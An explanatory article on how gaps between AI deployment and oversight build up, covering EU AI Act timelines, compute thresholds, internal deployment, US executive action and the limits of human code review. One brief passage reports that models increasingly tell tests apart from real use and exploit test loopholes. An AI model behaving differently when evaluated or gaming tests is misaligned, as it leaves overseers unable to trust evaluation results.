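# How gaps between AI deployment and oversight build up over time

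## What is a gap between AI deployment and oversight?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, answer customers, summarise research and operate computers, often with little human supervision. Companies and governments oversee these systems through arrangements such as internal reviews, tests by outside evaluators, inspections, laws and lawsuits. An oversight gap is the difference between what deployed AI does or can do and what they can reach, see, judge and stop in time through those arrangements. Some gap always exists, because nobody can examine every use of a technology that hundreds of millions of people can use. The gap may widen through small steps that nobody chose as a policy, and its size may become clear only after something has gone wrong.

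### Deployment and oversight structures

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review to which more than 100 experts contributed, defines deployment as making an AI system available for its intended use. It distinguishes the model, which is the trained network, from the system, which also includes the interface, filters and tools that turn the model into a product. GPT-5 is a model, for example, and ChatGPT is a system. Different companies may supply the two. A retailer's customer-service chatbot might run on another firm's model, in which case the retailer had no part in training the model and the developer may never learn what the retailer's customers ask it.

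A developer can deploy a model externally, to private customers or the public, or internally, by using it inside the company for research, testing or daily work without releasing it. An internal model can still write code that the company runs and act on networked computers, so a definition of deployment that started at public release would leave out much of what oversight has to cover.

An oversight structure is any arrangement meant to watch, judge and correct an AI system. These structures include a company's own monitoring staff, outside evaluators, regulators, legislatures and courts, and they work at very different speeds. One may catch what another misses, so a weakness in one does not always leave a gap, but this depends largely on whether they are independent of one another. UN News (2026) notes that the companies developing the technology conduct many of the safety assessments themselves.

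### How many people and businesses use AI

The best regular figures on AI use come from the United States. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which draws on a survey repeated every two weeks, reports that between 17 and 20 per cent of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the share had reached 25.0 per cent by December 2026, and that 28.2 per cent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. Actual use was 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted half a year earlier, so a regulator that relied on their forecasts to plan its staffing would also have underestimated adoption. Comparisons with earlier years are unsafe because in November 2025 the bureau broadened its question from the use of AI "in producing goods or services"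 to its use in any business function.

Surveys of workers give higher numbers. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year as of August 2026, 32 per cent at least a few times a week, and 16 per cent daily. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the share using it at least a few times a year was 21 per cent when Gallup first asked in 2023.

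Business surveys report lower AI use than surveys of individuals partly because the headline business figure counts a shop with four staff and a bank with thousands as one firm each. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts use at 18 per cent of firms around the turn of the year, but at 32 per cent after weighting firms by employment. That is still below the 41 per cent of individuals who used generative AI for work in a November 2025 survey cited in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Some of the remaining difference may come from workers using AI that their employer never adopted. Gallup's figures are consistent with this, since only 49 per cent of employees say their organisation has integrated AI, against the 53 per cent who use it. At least 4 per cent of employees therefore use AI at work without knowing of any decision by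 their employer to bring it in. Only 26 per cent say their organisation has communicated a clear plan for AI. These figures don't measure oversight directly, but a firm will struggle to check tools that it does not know its staff are using.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that over a billion people worldwide used conversational AI each week by July 2026. Counts of users and firms do not measure coverage, which is the share of AI systems, uses or actions to which a given check applies. Coverage would show how much of this activity anyone oversees.

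### Four parts of the gap

An oversight gap can be divided into four parts: legal reach, visibility, ability to judge, and power to act in time. The division is only an aid to analysis, and most real cases involve more than one part.

Legal reach is whether any binding rule applies to a given system or use. The European Union's AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but its central provisions on high-risk systems start later. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (Liu, 2026, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*). Until then, a company can deploy such a system without having to meet those obligations. Laws elsewhere often cover less. Bengio and colleagues write that AI risk management is still largely voluntary, with a few jurisdictions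 beginning to turn some practices into legal requirements.

Visibility is the overseer's ability to find out that a system exists, where it runs and what it does. Internal deployment is the clearest example of poor visibility. Outsiders know little about how developers build, safeguard and test their most advanced models, and they know least about the models that companies use only internally. Some of this secrecy is legitimate because companies have trade secrets to protect, but it leaves independent researchers and policymakers with less to study.

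An overseer with both authority and access may still be unable to tell whether a system is safe. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A good result may therefore show only how the model behaves when tested. Most countries, including many advanced economies, also lack the technical skill to assess the most capable models, according to the United Nations panel.

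The last part is the power to act in time, which can be missing when a model is open-weight. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. If someone later discovers a serious fault, the developer cannot recall the copies. Users can also remove the safeguards more easily than on a model the developer hosts, and can run the model where nobody monitors it. A regulator could have jurisdiction over the developer, fully understand the fault and judge the danger correctly, and still have no way to stop people from using the model.

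Strength in one part of oversight does little to make up for weakness in another. A regulator with sweeping legal powers can do little with them if it can't see inside the companies it regulates, and a disclosure rule achieves little if nobody who receives the disclosures can interpret them. The number of rules in force is therefore a poor guide to the size of the gap. UN News reports that more than 40 AI governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines exist worldwide, but that they are inconsistent with one another and their authors and users rarely test whether they work.

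### Governance lag and its three forms

The four parts describe what is missing at a given moment. Liu's idea of governance lag adds the element of time. Writing about embodied AI (AI in robots, autonomous vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world), Liu defines governance lag as a "delay and capability mismatch" between a measurable change in deployment and a response by institutions that can deal with the consequences. For Liu, a response ends the delay only if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded programme of adjustment or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count.

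Liu distinguishes observational, institutional and distributive lags, and proposes ways to measure each. Observational lag is the time it takes for deployment and its effects to become reliably visible. In Liu's example, mobile robots take over carrying goods in a warehouse while staff continue to pick, pack and deal with exceptions. Workers keep the same job titles, so employment statistics show no change, although the work and the demand for labour have shifted. Robot statistics do not help much either, because they count machines per 10,000 manufacturing employees and do not record which tasks the machines took over.

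Institutional lag is the delay between a verified signal and a substantive response. It can persist even when the data are good, because the responsible institutions may not be set up to handle the problem. Labour agencies deal with jobs and firms, while robots replace tasks within jobs. Competition authorities look at product markets, but the company that controls embodied AI may be a supplier of models or cloud computing, several steps removed from the warehouse where the effects appear.

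Distributive lag is the delay before help reaches the workers and regions that the technology harms. Owners of the technology may gain early, but social protection tends to start only after someone has formally lost a job, and many workers have no such protection.

The lags often occur in this order, because late observation leads to a late response, but Liu adds that they need not. A deployment can harm workers even when everyone can see it. A sector can also respond promptly to every deployment it knows of and still have a large governance lag, if reporting covers only a small share of what is in use.

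Two of the scheme's three lags, the observational and the institutional, apply easily to AI in general. The observational lag corresponds roughly to the problem of visibility, and the institutional lag to the problems of legal reach and power to act. The distributive lag is chiefly about wages and employment, and is more a consequence of weak governance than a component of oversight. For wider use, the scheme would also need to cover checks inside companies, which Liu leaves out by considering only public institutions, and overseers who see a system clearly but misjudge it, who have no separate place in it. Liu's argument is also forward-looking. Liu does not measure any of the three lags, and acknowledges that direct data on the deployment of general-purpose robots remain thin.

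### The pacing problem, Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

Liu presents governance lag as a special case of a much older observation, that technology tends to change faster than the law and institutions that govern it. Liu takes this idea, called the pacing problem, from a 2011 chapter by the legal scholar Gary Marchant. As a rough measure of how fast AI changes, the United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that rate held, the length of those tasks would grow by a factor of between 11 and 64 in the two years a legislature might spend on a statute. The calculation is crude, since longer software tasks are not the same as greater danger, but it gives an idea of how much AI may change between the drafting of a statute and the time it comes into force. Even after enactment,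 a rule can lose its effect as the world changes around its unchanged text, a process known as policy drift.

Collingridge's dilemma, from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that a new technology is easiest to shape early on, before anyone fully knows its consequences. By the time the consequences are visible, the technology is so embedded in work and daily life that it is hard to change.

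A third idea, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, describes the choice policymakers face when AI advances quickly and evidence about its risks is slow to appear. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The UN panel uses the same term but emphasizes the danger of waiting, since it may be too late to make the decision by the time the evidence exists. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears because Yoshua Bengio chairs the first group and co-chairs the UN panel.

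The three ideas overlap, and writers sometimes conflate them, but a change in circumstances would affect each differently. If a legislature could pass a well-drafted law in a single day, the pacing problem would largely disappear, but the other two would remain because legislators still would not know what the technology was going to do. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, laws would catch up and so, gradually, would the evidence, but businesses would keep building the existing systems into their operations, and control would keep getting harder, as Collingridge described. The evidence dilemma adds to Collingridge's account that the technology changes while researchers study it. He was concerned with effects that become clear as a technology spreads, whereas a careful study of last year's AI model may provide little information about the model in use by the time the study appears.

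The evidence dilemma is more severe for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues regard the evidence on cybersecurity and on harms from AI-generated media as already robust, while the case for some other risks rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Where good evidence exists and oversight still does not follow, the cause must be slow procedures, weak powers or a shortage of people able to use the evidence.

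### The comparison with debt

People often compare an oversight gap to debt, just as software engineers use "technical debt" for shortcuts in code that somebody will have to repair later. The comparison fits in two ways. A company that deploys a system before it has adequate checks benefits now and defers the cost. That cost also tends to grow, much as interest adds to a debt, because each further business process that comes to depend on the system makes a later correction more expensive (Collingridge's dilemma).

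This growth is less certain than interest on a loan, though, because a company may retire a poorly tested system before it does any harm. The more serious flaw in the comparison is that oversight gaps go unrecorded. A borrower can look up the sum, the rate and the repayment date, but nobody records the test that a team skipped, the use that a rule failed to cover or the model that no outsider examined, so neither the company nor its regulator can look up what is outstanding. A loan also has a lender, who has every reason to keep track of it and ask for repayment. The closest equivalent here is the public, and most people do not know they are in that position.

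## Why do laws and regulators fall behind deployed AI?

Laws fall behind AI in two ways. The first is the pacing problem, in which lawmaking is too slow to keep up with the technology. The delay continues after a statute passes because officials still have to set up the authorities and technical standards it depends on, but the gap should narrow when the new rules start to apply. The second is policy drift, which weakens statutes already in force. It can begin the day the rules start to apply, and it continues until somebody amends or reinterprets the text. The European Union's AI Act provides examples of both.

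### The timetable of the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it in June 2024. The Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), set four starting dates for different provisions, from February 2025 to August 2027.

| Date | AI Act | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | Approved developers can use OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020 |
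| November–December 2022 | Council agrees its negotiating position | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March–June 2023 | Parliament agrees its negotiating position | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| June–September 2024 | Parliament and Council adopt the Act, which enters into force on 1 August | OpenAI releases a preview of o1, which reasons at length before it answers |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
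| November 2025 | Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk rules | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 |
| July–August 2026 | Amendments enter into force and the Act applies in general | Anthropic restores two models that the US government had made it withdraw |

The EU adopted its AI Act a little over three years after proposing it in 2021, with general application more than five years after the proposal. The rules on high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, education and critical infrastructure, were central to the 2021 draft but are taking the longest. Companies will have to follow them from December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal.

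The legislature was responsible for only part of this. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general, so companies rely on technical standards to learn how to meet them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gives two main reasons for the postponement: the standards were late, and so were the national authorities that should have supervised companies. A law that depends on other bodies in this way can't start until all of them are ready.

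The rules for providers of general-purpose models also took effect in stages. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission would enforce them with fines only from August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and their developers may have retired many of them by then.

Postponement also reduces what the high-risk rules will cover once they start. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the starting date, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Each month of delay therefore adds to the stock of exempt systems. Frequently updated software may not stay exempt for long, but a stable product could keep the exemption for years.

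The Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), and they became law about eight months later. The European Parliament (2026) approved the final text on 16 June, and the Council followed on 29 June. The law firm Garrigues described publication on 24 July as coming at the very last minute, since the high-risk rules would otherwise have started on 2 August. The amendments also ban AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, a measure Parliament had backed in March. Changing dates and adding a narrow prohibition is much easier than drafting a whole statute, so the eight months can't fairly be compared with the three years the original Act took. They do show that the EU can legislate on AI within a year when the measure is limited, the deadline is close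 and most politicians agree.

### Policy drift

The political scientist Jacob Hacker developed the idea of policy drift in a 2004 article on the American welfare state. He found that the main social programmes protected people against a smaller share of the risks they faced, though their rules had changed little, because jobs had become less secure and fewer employers offered health insurance. Other researchers had concluded that the welfare state had survived, since the programmes were largely intact after two decades of attempts to cut them. The US federal minimum wage is a simpler example of drift. It stayed at $7.25 an hour from 2009 into the 2020s, and inflation cut its value each year without a vote in Congress.

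Hacker argued that drift is most likely when formal change is hard to pass and the officials who run the policy have little room to adapt it themselves. Officials who do have room may turn an old rule to a new purpose, which Hacker called conversion. Kathleen Thelen, a political scientist who studies how institutions change gradually, treats drift and conversion as two of several ways an institution can be transformed while its formal structure survives. In a 2015 chapter with Paul Pierson, Hacker and Thelen stressed that drift has its own politics. People who benefit from an outdated rule can weaken it without winning a vote, simply by stopping others from updating it. Few voters notice when an amendment fails to pass.

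On this account, a gap in AI law counts as drift only if the rule once worked, circumstances changed, and nobody adjusted the rule although they could have. A gap that existed when the rule was adopted is a drafting omission and may need a different remedy.

### Compute thresholds and gains outside the model

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", broadly the most capable models. Providers have to evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Regulators need to know which models qualify before anyone has fully tested them, so the Act relies on training compute, the total arithmetic used in training. It presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

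A common approximation for training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. The measure is attractive because a developer can calculate it before training starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but consider it the most suitable one at present.

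The total includes the computation used for the initial training run and for synthetic data and fine-tuning before deployment, according to the recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of that part of the Act. It excludes the computation used when people run the finished model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a growing share of progress comes from this later stage, and they distinguish gains from inference, systems and assets.

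An inference gain comes from letting a model use more computation to answer, for instance by reasoning longer or combining many attempts. With one such technique, a Qwen model of about four billion parameters performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. A systems gain comes from the software around the model, such as tools, memory or a program that coordinates several copies. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of this kind to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. An asset gain comes from something the developer never had, such as a government's classified data. Its size is very hard for outsiders to estimate because the holders keep such assets secret.

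The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one, but normally only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could build a far more capable hacking agent around the same model without using any training compute, so the rule would not normally apply.

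*Position* argues that the threshold misses some capability but does not measure how much, and Goemans and colleagues themselves ask for better metrics. Most of them also work at Google DeepMind, whose own models are subject to rules of this type. They address the objection that the base model still limits what any surrounding software can achieve, and many of the best-known systems gains, including Big Sleep, did need a model at or near the frontier. They answer that cheaper methods let more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the most capable systems still depend on the best models. Bengio and colleagues support both points. They found that extra computation at inference had brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science, but that more computation in initial training also continued to help. The threshold is therefore a weaker guide than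 it was, but it still has some use.

The timing fits Hacker's description well. OpenAI previewed o1, which made inference gains prominent, three months after the EU adopted the Act. But the Act's drafters left room for adjustment, so the conditions for drift are only partly present. The 10²⁵ threshold creates a presumption, while the underlying test is whether a model matches or exceeds the most advanced models, so the standard rises as they improve. The Commission can change the threshold or add other benchmarks without a new statute. It can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. As computing becomes cheaper and ordinary models cross the threshold, a provider can argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced.

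The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for companies to show compliance, partly covers the missing gains. Signatories agree to consider the software around a model and the computing power available at inference, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. They also run lighter evaluations at set points, which they may define by inference compute or by the tools a model can use.

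The Commission may still be unaware of some highly capable models. A provider has to notify it when a model meets the compute threshold or will do so. If a smaller model becomes just as capable by other means, its provider has the same safety duties in principle, but nothing comparable triggers a notification, so the Commission would have to find out by itself.

### Does the AI Act bind developers before release?

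Articles 51 to 55 of the EU AI Act define systemic-risk models and list their providers' duties, but commentators disagree on how far those duties apply before release. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* takes the view that they apply once a model is on the market, and so may not have covered the unreleased model behind most of that July 2026 intrusion. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment, but makes a detailed case that it does. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour. Much of the disagreement disappears if one distinguishes models that a company intends to sell from those it intends to keep in-house.

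A company that intends to sell a model in the EU has duties long before the sale. Article 55, in the July 2026 text reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The European Commission's guidelines say a model's life starts with the large pre-training run, the stage that builds its general abilities, and the Commission expects risk assessment from then on. Developers should estimate the training compute before that run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. Companies that follow the code must also confirm a written safety framework within four weeks of notifying and at least two weeks before the model goes on sale, and complete a full risk assessment before the sale.

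It is harder to tell how the Act applies to a model that stays inside the company, because the Act defines the provider of a general-purpose model as somebody who puts it on the EU market. A developer that never sold the model could argue that it isn't the provider. There are three answers to this argument, some stronger than others.

- The Commission counts some internal use as placing on the market. Its guidelines list the use of a model in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.
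- When a company builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market. Pistillo points out that the Act's definition of putting into service includes supply for the company's own use in the Union. There is an exception for purely internal processes, but in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, officials took the view that it does not extend to models with systemic risk.
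- The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. An unreleased research version of a model already on sale would then fall under the duties that apply to the released one.

However, the Act exempts some research. The recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* excludes models that a developer uses solely for research, development and prototyping before placing them on the market. Article 2(6) also exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. AI companies increasingly use their internal models to build the next ones, so the Act's coverage of these models depends heavily on whether that work counts as scientific research.

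Pistillo argues that it usually is not, drawing on EU chemicals law. That law limits scientific research to work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and treats scaling up a production process separately, as product development. By analogy, a model that helps engineers improve a commercial product would remain subject to the Act. The analogy is reasonable, but EU data protection law supports the opposite conclusion. Pistillo acknowledges that, under one of its recitals, "scientific research" is broad enough to include technological development and privately funded work.

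Under the current texts, the Act binds a developer before a model's release if the developer plans to release it in the EU. It probably also covers a frontier model that staff in the EU use for everyday work, and an internal variant of a model already on sale. Coverage is weakest when a company uses a model from a new pre-training run only for research, or only in offices outside the EU. The Next Web's conclusion about the Hugging Face case therefore depends on whether OpenAI's research model shared a pre-training run with a model on the EU market. These readings are not final, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's guidelines do not bind companies, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

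Drift explains only part of this uncertainty. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023, so legislators could have known about internal deployment more than a year before they adopted the Act. The omission was there from the start, and it has come to matter more as companies hand more of their own work to unreleased models. The wording could have been clearer, as it is in California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI that expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models.

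### Executive action in the United States

The United States has no federal statute comparable to the AI Act, and none of the bills before Congress has become law. The federal government has instead acted through the executive branch. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October 2026 by the legal publication Lawfare, analyses the results of this executive action.

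On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare argues that these steps amount to a licensing system in practice, because a company that has seen the government take a competitor's product off the market will hesitate to refuse a "voluntary" review. But two cases are limited evidence of a system, and a later administration could drop the practice as quickly as this one adopted it.

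This is close to what Hacker called conversion. Governments normally use export controls to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals, but here officials used them to decide whether a company could offer a model at all. This approach almost entirely avoids the pacing problem, since 19 days passed between the model's withdrawal and its restoration. But when Parliament and the Council write a law, companies and the public can read what it requires. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration would not disclose how its testing framework works (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders cannot tell what a model has to pass, or whether officials apply the same standard to every company.

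### Regulators' capacity

Even a clear and timely law needs people to enforce it. The EU's 2026 amendments gave more work to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It now has sole responsibility for many AI systems built by the same corporate group as the underlying model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. When national authorities ask it to act on a system it supervises, it has four months to tell them whether it will.

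The European Parliament and Council wrote in a recital that the Commission should give the AI Office adequate money and equipment and enough permanent staff with technical expertise. A recital explains a law's purpose but does not provide a budget, and this one is expressly subject to the EU's normal budget procedure. The AI Office therefore has firm new duties but no guarantee of enough staff to carry them out. Some of those duties involve close reading at short notice. For example, companies that follow the code send the office their unredacted safety frameworks within five business days of confirming them.

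Member states had until August 2025 to designate their national authorities, and in July 2026 legislators were still citing delays in designating them as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules. The EU also needed more organisations able to inspect high-risk products. Under certain conditions, the amendments let bodies that already certify products under other EU safety laws assess AI systems for 18 months before they are designated under the AI Act. They will need a designation to continue after that period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in such products begin.

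These signs of strain don't measure how severe it is. An authority may be late because it cannot recruit engineers, or because its government never made the appointment a priority. The first cause would fit the United Nations panel's finding that most countries lack the skill to assess the most capable models. The second would be a lack of political will, which more engineers would not fix.

### Existing law, caution and deliberate delay

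People often respond to claims of a legal gap by pointing out that many existing laws already apply to AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible when its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal applied ordinary principles of negligence and needed no AI statute. Goemans and colleagues similarly note that product liability, data protection and consumer law often apply to companies that build on AI models. The Next Web reported that after the Hugging Face intrusion, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena and 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents.

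Existing liability law works well for products that deal directly with the public, because a customer who receives bad advice knows about it, can identify the company and can bring a claim. It works less well where nobody outside the company knows that a system exists, or where the harm would be too large for compensation to repair. Liability can encourage a developer to test a model, but courts usually get involved only after something has happened. A count of AI uses that no AI-specific rule covers would therefore exaggerate the oversight gap for a shop's chatbot, but not by much for an unreleased frontier model.

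Slow lawmaking also protects against mistakes. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. Had Parliament and the Council passed it within a year, they would have enacted a law that contained little about systems like ChatGPT a few months before ChatGPT's release. Because they were still negotiating, they could add the chapter. *The closing window for AI governance*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, criticises the Act for taking over three years while the technology accelerated, but also warns that the EU's efforts may be premature and could lock institutions into the wrong course. These two concerns are compatible, as Collingridge's dilemma would suggest, but a faster procedure would make the second problem worse.

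Taking more time did not remove every error, either. In 2026 legislators narrowed the definition of a "safety component" because they thought the original would have classed too many products as high-risk. They also relaxed companies' duty to ensure that their staff understood AI, after finding that it burdened smaller firms. These corrections drew on experience that more debate before 2024 could not have supplied. This is a reason to make laws easier to revise, rather than to rush them or try to perfect them in advance.

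Finally, legislators sometimes choose to delay. In March 2026, Parliament adopted its position on postponing the high-risk rules by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Members wanted standards and guidance to be ready before companies had to comply. There is a good case for that, since a company cannot easily prove that it meets a requirement nobody has yet spelled out. But the delay disadvantages other people, such as job applicants whom an AI system screens in 2027 without the safeguards that the Act had promised them for August 2026. Parliament could have kept the original date and accepted a rougher start.

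Unlike drift, this kind of postponement happens through a public vote, so voters can hold members accountable for it. Parliament also insisted on fixed dates so that companies would know when the rules begin. If the standards are late again in 2027, legislators will have to choose between letting the rules start without them and voting for a second delay.

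## How do checks weaken inside the organisations that build and use AI?

Companies do much of the checking of AI themselves, whether or not a law requires it. Engineers read each other's code before it enters a product, managers approve releases, and staff read AI-written letters before sending them to customers. A company can keep all of these checks and still have much less scrutiny than it once had. Its reviewers may have more work than they can read, or they may gradually lower their standard for what counts as a proper check.

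### Review capacity and the volume of AI output

Suppose that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little step-by-step direction, make 100 changes a day to a company's software, and that engineers can review all 100 but no more. Every six months, the number of changes doubles, while hiring or better tools raise the number the engineers can review by 10 per cent. After n half-years, the share of changes they can review is (1.1 ÷ 2)ⁿ, or 0.55ⁿ.

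| Months | Changes a day | Changes engineers can review | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 6 | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| 12 | 400 | 121 | 30% |
| 18 | 800 | 133 | 17% |
| 24 | 1,600 | 146 | 9% |

Nobody at this company decided to stop reviewing code. Its engineers review 46 per cent more changes than they did two years earlier, so a manager who counted completed reviews would see an improvement. If the company required a review of every change, each review would have to get shorter. A review that took half an hour at the start would have to take less than three minutes after two years. Coverage would stay at 100 per cent on paper, which would make this kind of weakening harder to notice.

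The growth rate in the example is realistic for at least one AI developer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged (added to its main codebase) as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) gives more recent figures from the company's stock market prospectus. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of code contributions in September, and engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as they had on average in 2024.

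Measured from the middle of 2024, an eightfold increase means doubling about every seven and a half months, and a 45-fold increase means doubling about every four and a half months. The six-month doubling time in the example lies between the two. Some of the very large jump from eight to 45 in a single quarter may come from a difference in measurement, because the earlier figure describes a typical engineer, while a few very heavy users of AI could pull up an average.

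Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. This caveat matters less for reviewers' workload, because long-winded code takes longer to read even if it achieves no more. Fortune (2026) quotes the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny as saying he shipped 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that somebody else normally reviews before it is final. A colleague who spent eight hours reviewing the 27 would have had about 18 minutes for each.

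Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. Claude already does part of the review, checking proposed changes for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic tested this automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The company's engineers had missed those bugs, so the tool is a valuable addition to human review, but it would be a much less reassuring replacement because it would have missed the other two-thirds.

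A company might also manage well by reviewing only the riskiest 9 per cent of changes, since many changes are trivial and reading every one carefully would waste time. But somebody has to sort all 1,600 changes by risk before the engineers can choose which 146 to read, and if an AI system does the sorting, no person will read the risky changes it wrongly ranks as low-risk.

*AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 66 per cent of computer security teams could not keep pace with their automated alerts. The paper attributes part of the load to AI detection tools that raise many false alarms, although the survey figure alone does not show how much.

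### How well do people review AI output?

The example assumed that engineers find the faults in the changes they review. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who had at least basic Python programming skills. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a "silent defect", which passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

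Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. They did something beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, but they examined a risk connected with the task's requirements in only 40 and recognised the defect in only 30. For example, one program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

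Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. After participants saw their results for the first three tasks, the share they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent, although practice may explain some of that rise. The tasks were small and artificial, and success ranged from 8 per cent on one to 75 per cent on another, so the overall rate is weak evidence about professional teams. The finding about confidence is more useful to a manager, because asking reviewers how sure they are will not identify the bad reviews.

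Better tools may speed up review without making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, people working with the agent got the wrong result in ten of 12 attempts to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. For the third, the researchers designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A study of 12 people could easily fail to detect a modest gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence suggests that such tools should not be judged by how users feel about them.

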